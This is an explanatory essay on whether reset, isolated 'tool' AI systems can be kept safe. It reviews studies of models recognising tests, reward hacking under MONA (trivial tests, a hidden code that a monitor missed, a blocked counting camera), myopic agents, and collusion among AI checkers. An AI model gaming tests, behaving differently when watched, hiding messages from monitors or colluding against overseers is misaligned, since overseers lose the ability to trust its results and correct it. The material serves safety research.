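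Agents with web access depend less on what the model already knows. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News. The agent received summaries of their posts, with names and direct identifiers removed, and searched the web for the people who wrote them. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. All 338 had linked their real identities on the forum, so they were probably easier to find than people who were hiding. The agent had both a long record of each user's posts and an outside channel, the web. Removing both protects an obscure engineer fairly well but a prolific one much less.

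The part service can do most of what is needed by keeping prose out. Fifty numbers in a form have no writing style, though the unusual hole spacing remains as a clue. Asking the customer to rephrase a note, or having another AI rewrite it, is less reliable, because Desai and colleagues found that rewriting leaves clues in the content. The operator also has to check what the surrounding software adds. In an early run, the team saw Anthropic's coding program quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. They then ran nearly all of the tests through a direct connection that doesn't supply such details. The standing instructions that people write for their assistants can also identify them. In the LessWrong follow-up, Opus 4.7 identified the author of one set of instructions even after the location and the most telling preferences had been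 removed.

Asking the model which detail revealed the customer's identity may not help. Piper says the reasons it gave for naming her were "often absolute nonsense", and she suspects that the model makes them up afterwards.

Models can also recognise other models' writing. This weakens one part of the strawberry example, in which an AI checks an experiment without knowing who or what designed it. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It almost never named the exact model if that model was from 2026. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so a terse laboratory protocol may be harder to attribute.

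### Recognising a test

A model's ability to infer that it is being tested matters more than its ability to infer the customer's name. If it can tell, it may behave well in the test and differently in use, and the pre-release testing that Drexler relied on then proves much less.

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the top score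 on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and corrected some of the method's faults. Using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, they asked each of twelve models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in every commercial family.

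Each transcript in this experiment is a single input, so a reset doesn't prevent the recognition. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. A model that hid its ability would score too low.

Models sometimes remark without being asked that they may be in a test, which is further evidence that they can recognise one. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs of one kind. They also cite the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are a lower limit. By 2026 the remarks had become an obstacle to testing. *Evaluation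 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model voiced its suspicions so often that the results would be unreliable.

Recognising a test also changes how at least some models behave. Several groups found an internal signal for "this is a test" in open models, and strengthening or suppressing it changed safety-relevant behaviour.

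The part service is easier to test realistically than most systems because an operator can replay real orders from last month. If the test orders are a random sample of real ones, no system, however capable, can tell the test from real use better than chance, since the data fit both explanations equally well, as titotal argues about the apple. Replaying works less well for conversations because, unlike a single order, they contain earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that transcripts carry traces of the model that wrote those replies, that this affected how test-like the transcripts appeared, and that regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the traces.

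Replayed orders can only test ordinary behaviour, though. To find out whether the model would exploit a security hole or sabotage a rival's part, the operator has to write an order that offers the chance. Such orders are rare in real use, so receiving one is a clue that it may be a test.

### Taking knowledge out of the weights

If inference depends on what the weights contain, the thorough remedy is to put less into them. This is the purpose of Drexler's intelligence distillation. Developers with an AI that can design better AIs would normally ask it for a smarter successor. He suggests asking for a smaller one:

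1. The developers set a range of tests that a system can pass only by learning from a suitable course of instruction.
2. They have the AI rewrite itself as the most compact program that still passes.
3. They teach copies of the result from material that people have selected and audited, which he calls knowledge metering.

Step 2 removes facts because they take up room and are easy to teach later. A compact language learner, for instance, has no reason to include a dictionary, and it can't work one out, because logic doesn't determine which sounds mean "bolt" in Welsh. Drexler says the same of most of history and biology, and even of chemistry, which depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Roughly, only mathematics, logic and the general theory of computing must remain.

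Plans are lost for the same reason. A specific plan for acting on the outside world consists of facts about that world, which a general learner doesn't need. A hostile system might still hide a plan inside machinery that the learner does need. Drexler answers that the rewriting AI can build new, simpler machinery with the same function, so people can discard the old machinery without understanding it. That is a good answer if the rewriting AI is trustworthy, but if it has the hostile plan itself, it could write the plan into the new machinery. For that case, Drexler relies on an earlier checkpoint, if a sound one exists.

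Another problem with distillation is that it removes facts but deliberately keeps a superhuman ability to learn. The product is a reasoner of the kind Yudkowsky described, and what it comes to know depends on what people show it. Drexler writes that the limits on inference will sometimes be clear, but that for samples of informal knowledge about the world, the extent of inference "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". For example, a system taught only with bracket designs can infer the strength of gravity from the loads, and the size of a spanner and of the hand that holds it from the gaps left around the bolts. Compressing the trained specialist again stops further learning but doesn't remove what it has already inferred.

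Language models are nearly the opposite of a distilled learner, and the authorship results follow from how much public text they were trained on. Desai and colleagues note that deleting one's writing from the web doesn't remove it from the weights of existing models. To stay out of a model's weights, the writing would have to be gone before the model was trained.

Filtering the training data is the closest practical technique to knowledge metering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on text filtered to remove hazardous material, particularly on biology, and compared weak and strong filters with no filter. It found that filtering in several stages generally did less damage to the models' other knowledge than filtering in a single stage, but kept slightly more of the hazardous biology.

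A filter of this kind removes a fairly well-defined subject. The tool proposal would require removing knowledge of people, companies, inspections and AI itself. That knowledge appears in novels, news and software manuals, so a filter that caught it all would leave little to train on. Removing particular facts looks more feasible. Opus 5.5 named almost none of the authors unfamiliar to it, which suggests that a model trained without a company's documents would have trouble recognising the company's orders. This extrapolates from a correlation, and nobody appears to have tested it on engineering data.

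Knowledge that filtering keeps out of a model's weights can also return through the context for a single run, such as when someone pastes a textbook chapter into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reports that combining strong filtering with circuit breakers, one of the methods used for scoping, improves resistance to attacks through the context. A sealed tool needs this protection less than a public chatbot does, because the operator controls what goes in and the reset clears what the model read. A filtered model that can search the web has no such limit on what it reads.

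## Can a system that forgets still pursue a long-term aim?

A sealed tool may work out which plant ordered a bracket, but it loses that conclusion when the run ends. Supporters of the tool proposal rely heavily on this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A plan that does large-scale harm takes many runs to carry out.
2. To take the next step in a plan, a run needs information about the earlier steps.
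3. A reset removes everything that earlier runs learned or decided.
4. Therefore a system that its operators reset cannot carry out such a plan.

Let *x* be the input to a run, *y* the output and *h* the history of all earlier runs. A system with memory gives each output with some probability P(*y* | *x*, *h*). With a complete reset, P(*y* | *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *x*), so two identical orders have the same chance of getting each possible design, whatever came before. The system therefore can't follow any plan whose next step depends on something in the history that is missing from the current input. A reset still allows plans that the system can follow from the current input alone, and the argument overlooks these.

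### Chess without memory

Suppose somebody resets a chess program after every move, then gives it the current position and asks for the best reply. The program has no record of how the game has gone. It can still beat a strong player over sixty moves, because the board carries the results of its earlier moves forward and the program chooses moves that help it win each time it runs.

Outside chess, the results of a run can last in a file, a contract or somebody's habits, and a reset clears none of these. A system can build on those results if its input describes the current situation and its output can change it. The part service hardly meets the first condition, because a specification gives a load and some bolt holes but not whether last month's brackets sold, failed or led a customer to reorganise a workshop. For this service, the limit on context does more than the reset to prevent long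 plans. A model that advises a company on strategy is much closer to the chess program, since the managers have to describe their current situation in each session to get useful advice.

A long plan can also fit into a single answer. A model can write a ten-year strategy for a company in a few minutes, and the staff can follow it for ten years without running the model again. A model can also write a computer program that keeps running after the model's own run has ended. An operator can prevent this only by limiting the output to something too small to hold a strategy, such as fifty dimensions for a bracket. A two-hundred-page report has plenty of room for one.

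### Three thousand ties

The weights can also partly substitute for memory, because they are the same in every run. Suppose the part model produces 10,000 designs in a year, and in 3,000 of them the bolt patterns of two suppliers, A and B, would work equally well. A fair choice would give each supplier about 1,500 orders. If training has left the model with a fixed preference for A, A gets all 3,000. Each choice is defensible on its own and is made without information about the other 2,999, but together they move about 1,500 orders from B to A.

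A weaker preference has a smaller effect, but it still shows up in the totals:

| Share of ties that go to A | Expected orders for A | Orders above a fair share | Distance from a fair result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 1,560 | 60 | 2.2 |
| 55% | 1,650 | 150 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 54.8 |

A fair count would vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(3,000 × ½ × ½), or about 27 orders. Luck could easily explain a surplus of 60 orders over one year, but not one of 150. Nobody could find the 55% preference by inspecting a single design, because every design is sound.

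The operator has an advantage because they can keep records across runs and the model can't. A tally of how the model broke ties would expose the preference, and a separate program that breaks ties at random would remove its effect. Both remedies require somebody to recognise a tie. This is feasible when a simulator scores both designs, but much harder when a model recommends one of two job applicants, since nobody can be certain they were equally good.

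Such a preference has much the same effect as a long-term aim while circumstances stay the same. But it can't, by itself, produce a scheme in stages, such as treating the suppliers equally until B goes out of business and then recommending A's most expensive parts. The model's answers would have to change between stages, so its input must indicate which stage the scheme has reached. A list of available suppliers in the specification would do this if B were missing from it. An operator who worries about staged schemes therefore has to check what each input reveals about the progress of earlier work.

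### Ten years of helpful advice

Two commenters debated a larger version of this problem in a 2023 forum exchange. One defended stateless systems by arguing that no entity exists to hold a ten-year plan, because nothing that could have goals or a continuing story about itself remains after a session closes. The commenter added that developers will replace the model long before ten years are up. For extra safety, the commenter suggested, developers could use a model from a different lineage (a separate branch of training) for the next session, making it harder for successive models to coordinate.

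The other commenter replied by imagining a version of ChatGPT that performs at the upper end of human level on every task, remembers nothing between sessions, and tries to be helpful as it understands the word. When users ask how to improve their working lives, it often suggests using ChatGPT more, which often does help. When OpenAI staff ask about the company's growth, it recommends improving ChatGPT and giving it more computing power, because a better ChatGPT would help more people. Its advice to other institutions has the same tendency. The critic expected that after ten years the system could have taken over the world in a practical sense, without ill will or any memory of past conversations.

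The system in this story can, without recognising itself, conclude that ChatGPT is useful, as any well-informed outsider might, from general knowledge and what the user has said about the situation.

The defender answered that this attributes agency to the wrong party, because the companies and governments using such tools would be the ones gaining wealth and power. The critic considered this a difference in wording that didn't change the expected outcome. The defender also argued that a system seeks power when it has an outer goal, such as making more money, that persists across sessions like a running counter. Without such a goal, no run would benefit from a better position later.

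The supplier example counts against this last point. Supplier A may gain 1,500 orders although no run benefits and nobody is counting them. The defender is right that no single run holds the plan, but the critic's argument requires only a tendency that favors the same outcome in millions of sessions, and people who keep following the advice. Changing lineages helps only if the new model lacks the tendency, and developers would presumably train every lineage to be helpful.

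The story is still a thought experiment, and its weak point is the assumption that people would reliably follow the advice. A company that sees its costs rise can ignore the next recommendation to buy more AI. It is easier to check whether the model tends to favor its own product. A tester could ask for the same business advice many times, changing only whether the product is the model's own or a rival's, and compare how often the model recommends each.

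By the end of the exchange, the critic was about 75% confident that commercial systems would do more to avoid building up state than the critic had first expected. The critic still thought that assistants with memory would be tempting to build. Such assistants have since become common, so the concession now looks too generous.

### An agent in a locked room

If forgetting can't rule out long-term aims, designers might try to make a system myopic, so that it cares only about results within the current run. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that one such design works under certain assumptions. Their agent learns by reinforcement, which means that it looks for actions that earn a high numerical reward. The usual worry about a very capable agent of this kind is that it would seize control of whatever supplies the reward.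 They call theirs BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", and it works as follows:

1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. A run lasts for a fixed number of exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the software first ends the run and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange.
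3. The agent chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current run.
4. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then the computer has recorded every reward for the run.

Power outside the room is therefore useless to the agent. Even if it could work out in detail how to take over the world, it would have no reason to do so, because the takeover would come too late to earn it any reward.

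BoMAI keeps a record of all its earlier runs and uses it to improve. In some runs a human mentor chooses its actions so that it can learn from them. It consults the mentor less and less, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The design therefore shows that myopia and forgetting are separate properties. BoMAI's aims expire with each run even though it keeps what it has learned. Drexler's reset removes what a system has learned without changing its aims.

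The four steps describe how the room works, but the agent has to learn this for itself and could get it slightly wrong. It could conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which somebody could alter after the run, rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence. An agent that believed its reward was the number in memory might try to persuade the operator to leave the room and start something that would later change that number.

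To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour hypotheses that use little working memory to predict the events of a run. A hypothesis that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks it throughout. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by β, a number less than 1. If β is one half, twenty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million.

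They call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's own actions in that run have caused. The theorem is that

lim<sub>β→0</sub> P(from some run onwards, the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis) = 1.

The designers can bring the probability of lasting safety as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes the result as the agent eventually learning that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward.

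The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- The truth about the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. To guarantee this, the agent has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody could build it as described. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. They support this with data from a public leaderboard, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. That is thin evidence for such an important step.
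- The room lets no information out while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many runs the agent needs before it becomes safe. For the early runs, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon notice that rewards stop when the door opens, and that this should happen long before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but the argument doesn't carry over to a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first run.

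A myopic agent can still be dishonest inside the room, because it is rewarded for convincing the operator, even if its answer is wrong. The sealed room is also essential, because outside access can be useful to an agent within a single run, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

### Myopic objectives and far-sighted results

Training a system on a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee that the system will be short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simple test of this. In each round, a program predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

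The trick raises the error a little in the current round and reduces it by more in the next. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 in each round. A program that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and, from the second round on, none on the first, for a total of about 1.25 instead of 2. A program designed to minimize only the current round's error should not use the trick, because the reduction always comes a round later.

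Ordinary training, which adjusted the guesses according to the error in the current round, produced programs that ignored the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training around the first. It ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose guess had happened to drift above 0.5 was facing easier numbers by the time of the comparison, so it scored well and the second layer copied it. With this method, the programs often learned the trick, although they were still trained to reduce the error in the current round.

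In another test, an agent repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Defecting increased its immediate reward, while cooperating increased its reward in later rounds. The agent's objective counted only the immediate reward, but with some learning methods it still learned to cooperate with its future self.

These are toy problems, but a company could recreate them without noticing. Suppose the part service tries out five versions of its model, gives each to a different group of customers for six months, and keeps the version that draws the fewest complaints. One version might steer its customers towards simple, standard fittings. Their later orders would be easier, so they would complain less, and the company would keep that version. Each run is stateless, but the company chooses a version based on six months of results, so the selection process rewards effects over that whole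 period.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so none benefits from its own earlier influence. The part service could do this by sending each order to a randomly chosen version. Context swapping worked in both simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news feed, where the second layer of training had produced programs that changed their users' interests faster and further.

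More recent work applies myopia within a run. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that use an early step to rig the evaluation of a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains each step to increase the sum of present and future rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much the future counts. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains each step only on *r* + *a*, where *r* is the immediate reward and *a* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to judge without seeing how the step turns out. The agent can still learn to take steps that help in the long run, but only ones whose value the overseer can see in advance.

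Farquhar and colleagues had a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) write tests for a computer program and then write the program. The model received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer, so almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a hidden set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with each method.

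In two other settings, MONA also prevented behavior that ordinary training produced. In a simulated loan office, the ordinarily trained model learned to pass an applicant's nationality to its later decision in a hidden code that a monitor missed. In a small grid world, the ordinarily trained agent learned to block the camera that counted its work so that it could score twice.

The method doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering the user. Longer tricks could return when approval depended on how the agent's actions had turned out. The method may also keep an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer understands. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

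MONA also removes only the incentive that this stage of training creates. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that is coherent over a longer span. If a model had acquired its preference for supplier A from its initial training text, there would be no particular reason to expect MONA to remove it.

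### Predictions that make themselves true

A published forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as the forecasts of company profits did in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. LessWrong's page on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists Abram Demski's 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, first among its posts.

Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%, so either forecast is correct once published.

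A system rewarded for accuracy may score better with the alarming forecast. When the published probability *p* is correct, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. The alarming forecast has the lower error because the panic it causes makes the bank's collapse easier to predict. The system can favor this forecast without memory or any aim beyond its score on one answer. A counterfactual oracle avoids the problem because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

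Removing the reward for accurate published forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that when several forecasts would each come true if published, even a purely predictive system in effect chooses among them. Because each forecast would be accurate, something else in the system must determine the choice. As in the supplier tie, where a bolt pattern was at stake, a tendency too weak to matter anywhere else could decide whether the bank survives.

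### Having no aim

A system that is reset after each order may still have a long-term aim that it cannot carry out. If the restriction fails, for example because an operator adds a file of notes that lasts from one order to the next, that system can begin a long scheme. A system with no aims of its own would have no reason to use the notes that way. Until then, the two may behave identically, so good behaviour under restrictions is poor evidence of which kind of system the operator has.

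Bengio and colleagues want to build a system with no aims. They describe agency as resting on three pillars: affordances (what a system is able to do in the world), goal-directedness, and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to cause a loss of human control. Their design, called Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. It keeps the intelligence and restricts the rest:

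- **Output.** Given a question and a proposed answer, the system returns the probability that the answer is true. Each question should have a single correct probability, so the system has nothing to choose.
- **State.** Every question goes to a fresh instance, so the same question always gets the same result.
- **Training.** The training objective is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the system's answers do in the world.
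- **Questions.** Users can ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or its answer has no effect.

Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody had built the full system when Bengio and colleagues described it. They note that researchers had used the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields. Their more modest near-term plan is to fine-tune an existing leading model to estimate the risks of actions that other AI systems propose.

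Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. In the supplier example, a part model that always picks A therefore has a goal, however small. They add that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, which is one of their reasons for using fresh instances. But the preference for A persists in the weights, so the second restriction can't remove goals of this kind, and the design has to rely on the first and third.

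The restriction on output does help. There is one right answer for the probability that a bracket with A's bolt pattern will hold its load, and one for B's. If both answers are 0.95, the customer has to break the tie. But a trained network only approximates the right answers. Suppose it says 0.951 for A and 0.949 for B every time, and the customer's software orders the bracket with the higher number. A gets all 3,000 orders again, this time because of errors of 0.001. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating how large the system's errors might be. The customer could then treat any difference smaller than the likely error as a tie and choose at random.

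A question can also have no single right answer. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*. If a user asks about a situation *X* that the system's data rule out completely, both probabilities are zero, so any answer fits and the system is again free to choose. Questions about imagined worlds carry this risk, so whoever writes them has to make sure that the assumptions are at least possible.

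Bengio and colleagues think a hidden aim is unlikely to survive inside one of the theories, because the training favours short theories and an aim makes a theory longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Pursuing an aim would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. They call for more research on this point. The argument is weaker for an ordinary language model, whose training doesn't compare explicit theories by length.

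A user could pursue a long-term aim through a system that has no aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe how somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and adding the results to the next question. The user would supply the goal and keep track of what had happened so far, so the system wouldn't need to remember anything. As a safeguard, they propose using a second instance to estimate the harm an answer could do and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They acknowledge that technical measures can't prevent this misuse without laws and agreements to back them up.

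## Can separate runs act together without sharing memory or messages?

Bengio and colleagues propose having a second instance check Scientist AI's answers for possible harm. Many versions of the tool proposal include a step like this, because the person who receives an answer often can't judge it. In the part service, one model could design the bracket and five others could check it, each in its own run. Any one of the five could reject the design.

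The arrangement fails if the checkers collude, that is, if they cooperate with the designer or with one another against the purpose of the people using them. It also fails if they all miss the same faults, which can happen without any intent. Both failures look the same to the operator, who gets five approvals for a bad bracket.

If AI systems collude over a channel that somebody left open, their isolation has failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had such a channel. It is harder to know whether systems could act together if they were fully isolated and exchanged no messages.

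### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What supplies the hindrance in the part service |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Five checkers instead of one |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins | One rejection stops the design |
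| Similar systems, with shared histories and aims | Different systems, some with opposed aims | Checkers from several developers, trained to find faults |
| Free communication | Few and limited paths between systems | Isolation |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, with little to observe | The reset |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Task-only information |

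The tool proposal's three restrictions supply the last three hindrances. The first three depend on how the operator arranges the systems.

The reset makes it harder for runs to cooperate by trading favours. People who don't trust one another can still cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can return a favour or punish a betrayal. A checker that passes a poor design today keeps no record of the favour and can't find out whether the designer repaid it.

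Isolation and task-only information are less complete safeguards. The checkers still have to receive the design from the designer, and any spare room in it could carry a signal. This is another reason to deliver only fifty numbers. Task-only information can hide how many other checkers there are and who made them, but not the general practice of using AIs to check other AIs.

Adding checkers helps against collusion only if the rule gives each one real power to stop it. A commenter on Drexler's forum version of the argument doubted that larger numbers help, noting that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. That objection is fair when a coup needs only part of the circle. Suppose each of five checkers independently has an even chance of approving a bad design. The design gets through about 3% of the time if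 one rejection is enough to stop it, half the time if the majority decides, and 97% of the time if a single approval is enough.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the burden of proof

Yudkowsky's objection concerns systems much smarter than people. Suppose people set up 20 of them so that each is supposed to expose the others. If all 20 would do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to expect that people can make them betray one another. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate is high enough.

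Suppose a checker gains as much from successful collusion as it loses from a failed attempt, and one refusal exposes everyone who joined. It then gains on average by joining if the chance that all the others join is above one half. With four others who decide independently, each has to be at least 84% likely to join, and with 19 others, 96%. If the loss from exposure is nine times the gain from success, the figure for four others rises from 84% to 97%. Drexler's conditions raise the threshold for joining and make it harder for any system to be so sure of the others. Yudkowsky's position is in effect that good enough reasoners could be that sure anyway.

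His argument also holds only if each system has a goal that collusion would serve. A myopic checker rewarded for finding faults gets the most reward by reporting them.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". He claims that some arrangements of AI systems would not collude, so an opponent has to show that every arrangement would collude. He cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion made many implicit assumptions and that he had not seen an explicit version of it. Drexler added that a system clever enough to infer that similar systems exist would also infer that different ones exist, including hostile judges, and would recognise that collusion is risky.

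Yudkowsky answered that nobody should expect a formal proof. He granted that there is some possible set of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the rest. But he doubted that people could find such a set among the systems that current training methods produce, whose workings nobody can read.

The burden of proof depends on the decision being made. Drexler's standard is about right for deciding whether to abandon this whole line of research, because a general expectation that clever systems will find a way to collude doesn't rule out every possible design. But an operator who wants to rely on five particular checkers must show that those five are safe, and the existence of a safe arrangement somewhere isn't evidence of that. Drexler also makes the stronger claim that designers can robustly ensure that collusion doesn't arise, which needs separate evidence.

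Another commenter accepted Drexler's argument for large and carefully designed groups but sided with Yudkowsky about two AIs that debate each other without constraints. That distinction seems sensible because such a debate has most of the conditions that help collusion. It involves only two systems, often copies of one model, that exchange messages and respond to each other's moves.

### Matching choices without a message

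Some evidence suggests that people can coordinate without any channel between them. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries on average, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. Economists call such choices focal points.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind and compared the results with earlier ones from people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players received one of three instructions: pick an answer, guess what another player would pick, or try to match the other player. The models often coordinated at least as well as people. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups. The models did badly where the obvious answer depended on local culture,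 and people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions.

The models' advantage over people was largest when the instruction was only to pick, with no mention of matching. This suggests that much of their agreement comes from shared habits, like the preference for one supplier's bolt pattern, rather than from reasoning about one another. Extra reasoning didn't clearly help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

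So isolation does not by itself make the choices of separate runs independent. But picking the same item from a short list is much easier than agreeing, without communicating, on which faulty brackets to let through. These models match each other's choices by habit, so the results are also little evidence about the far more capable reasoners in Yudkowsky's argument, who might do so by calculation.

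### Copies as checkers

Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler's conditions. Given identical input, they compute identical probabilities for their answers. Each answer is drawn at random from those probabilities, so the answers can still differ. Running the same check five times may therefore catch a fault that one run missed by chance, but it won't catch one that the model reliably overlooks.

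Suppose five checkers each miss 30% of faulty designs. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a faulty design is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they are copies whose misses are perfectly correlated, that chance is 30%, the same as for a single checker.

Partial correlation can be nearly as harmful. Suppose 10% of faulty designs have a fault that none of the checkers can detect, such as a tendency to crack after a year of vibration, and the checkers catch the remaining faults independently. For each checker to catch 70% of all faulty designs, it has to catch about 78% of the detectable faults. Five checkers together would miss 10.05% of the faulty designs, and a hundred would miss 10%.

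A reset copy of a model is not an independent judge of that model's answers, even when it isn't told who wrote them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had produced them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. When the team hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the same error in 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong.

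Copies can also make Yudkowsky's kind of collusion easier. If a system reasons that its copies will decide as it does, it can treat their cooperation as nearly certain, so the threshold in the earlier calculation is no obstacle. One commenter told Drexler that collusion between copies seemed reasonably likely for this reason, and that nobody knew how to build systems that would ignore the connection between their own decisions and their copies' decisions.

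Drexler answered that for some purposes designers should count several copies as a single source of information. He also thought some restrictions work even on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and without a common clock they can't synchronize their actions. An operator can also restart a copy from its checkpoint and try it on many variations of the same order. A copy that would approve a bad design only under certain circumstances might then reveal this in one of the trials.

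### How different are different models?

One remedy is to use checkers from different developers. Several recent studies measured how much independence this adds, and most found less than would be expected from the number of models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and designs.

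Other studies convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This equals *n* when ρ = 0 and one when ρ = 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models that checked product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that chose the better of two responses.

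| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

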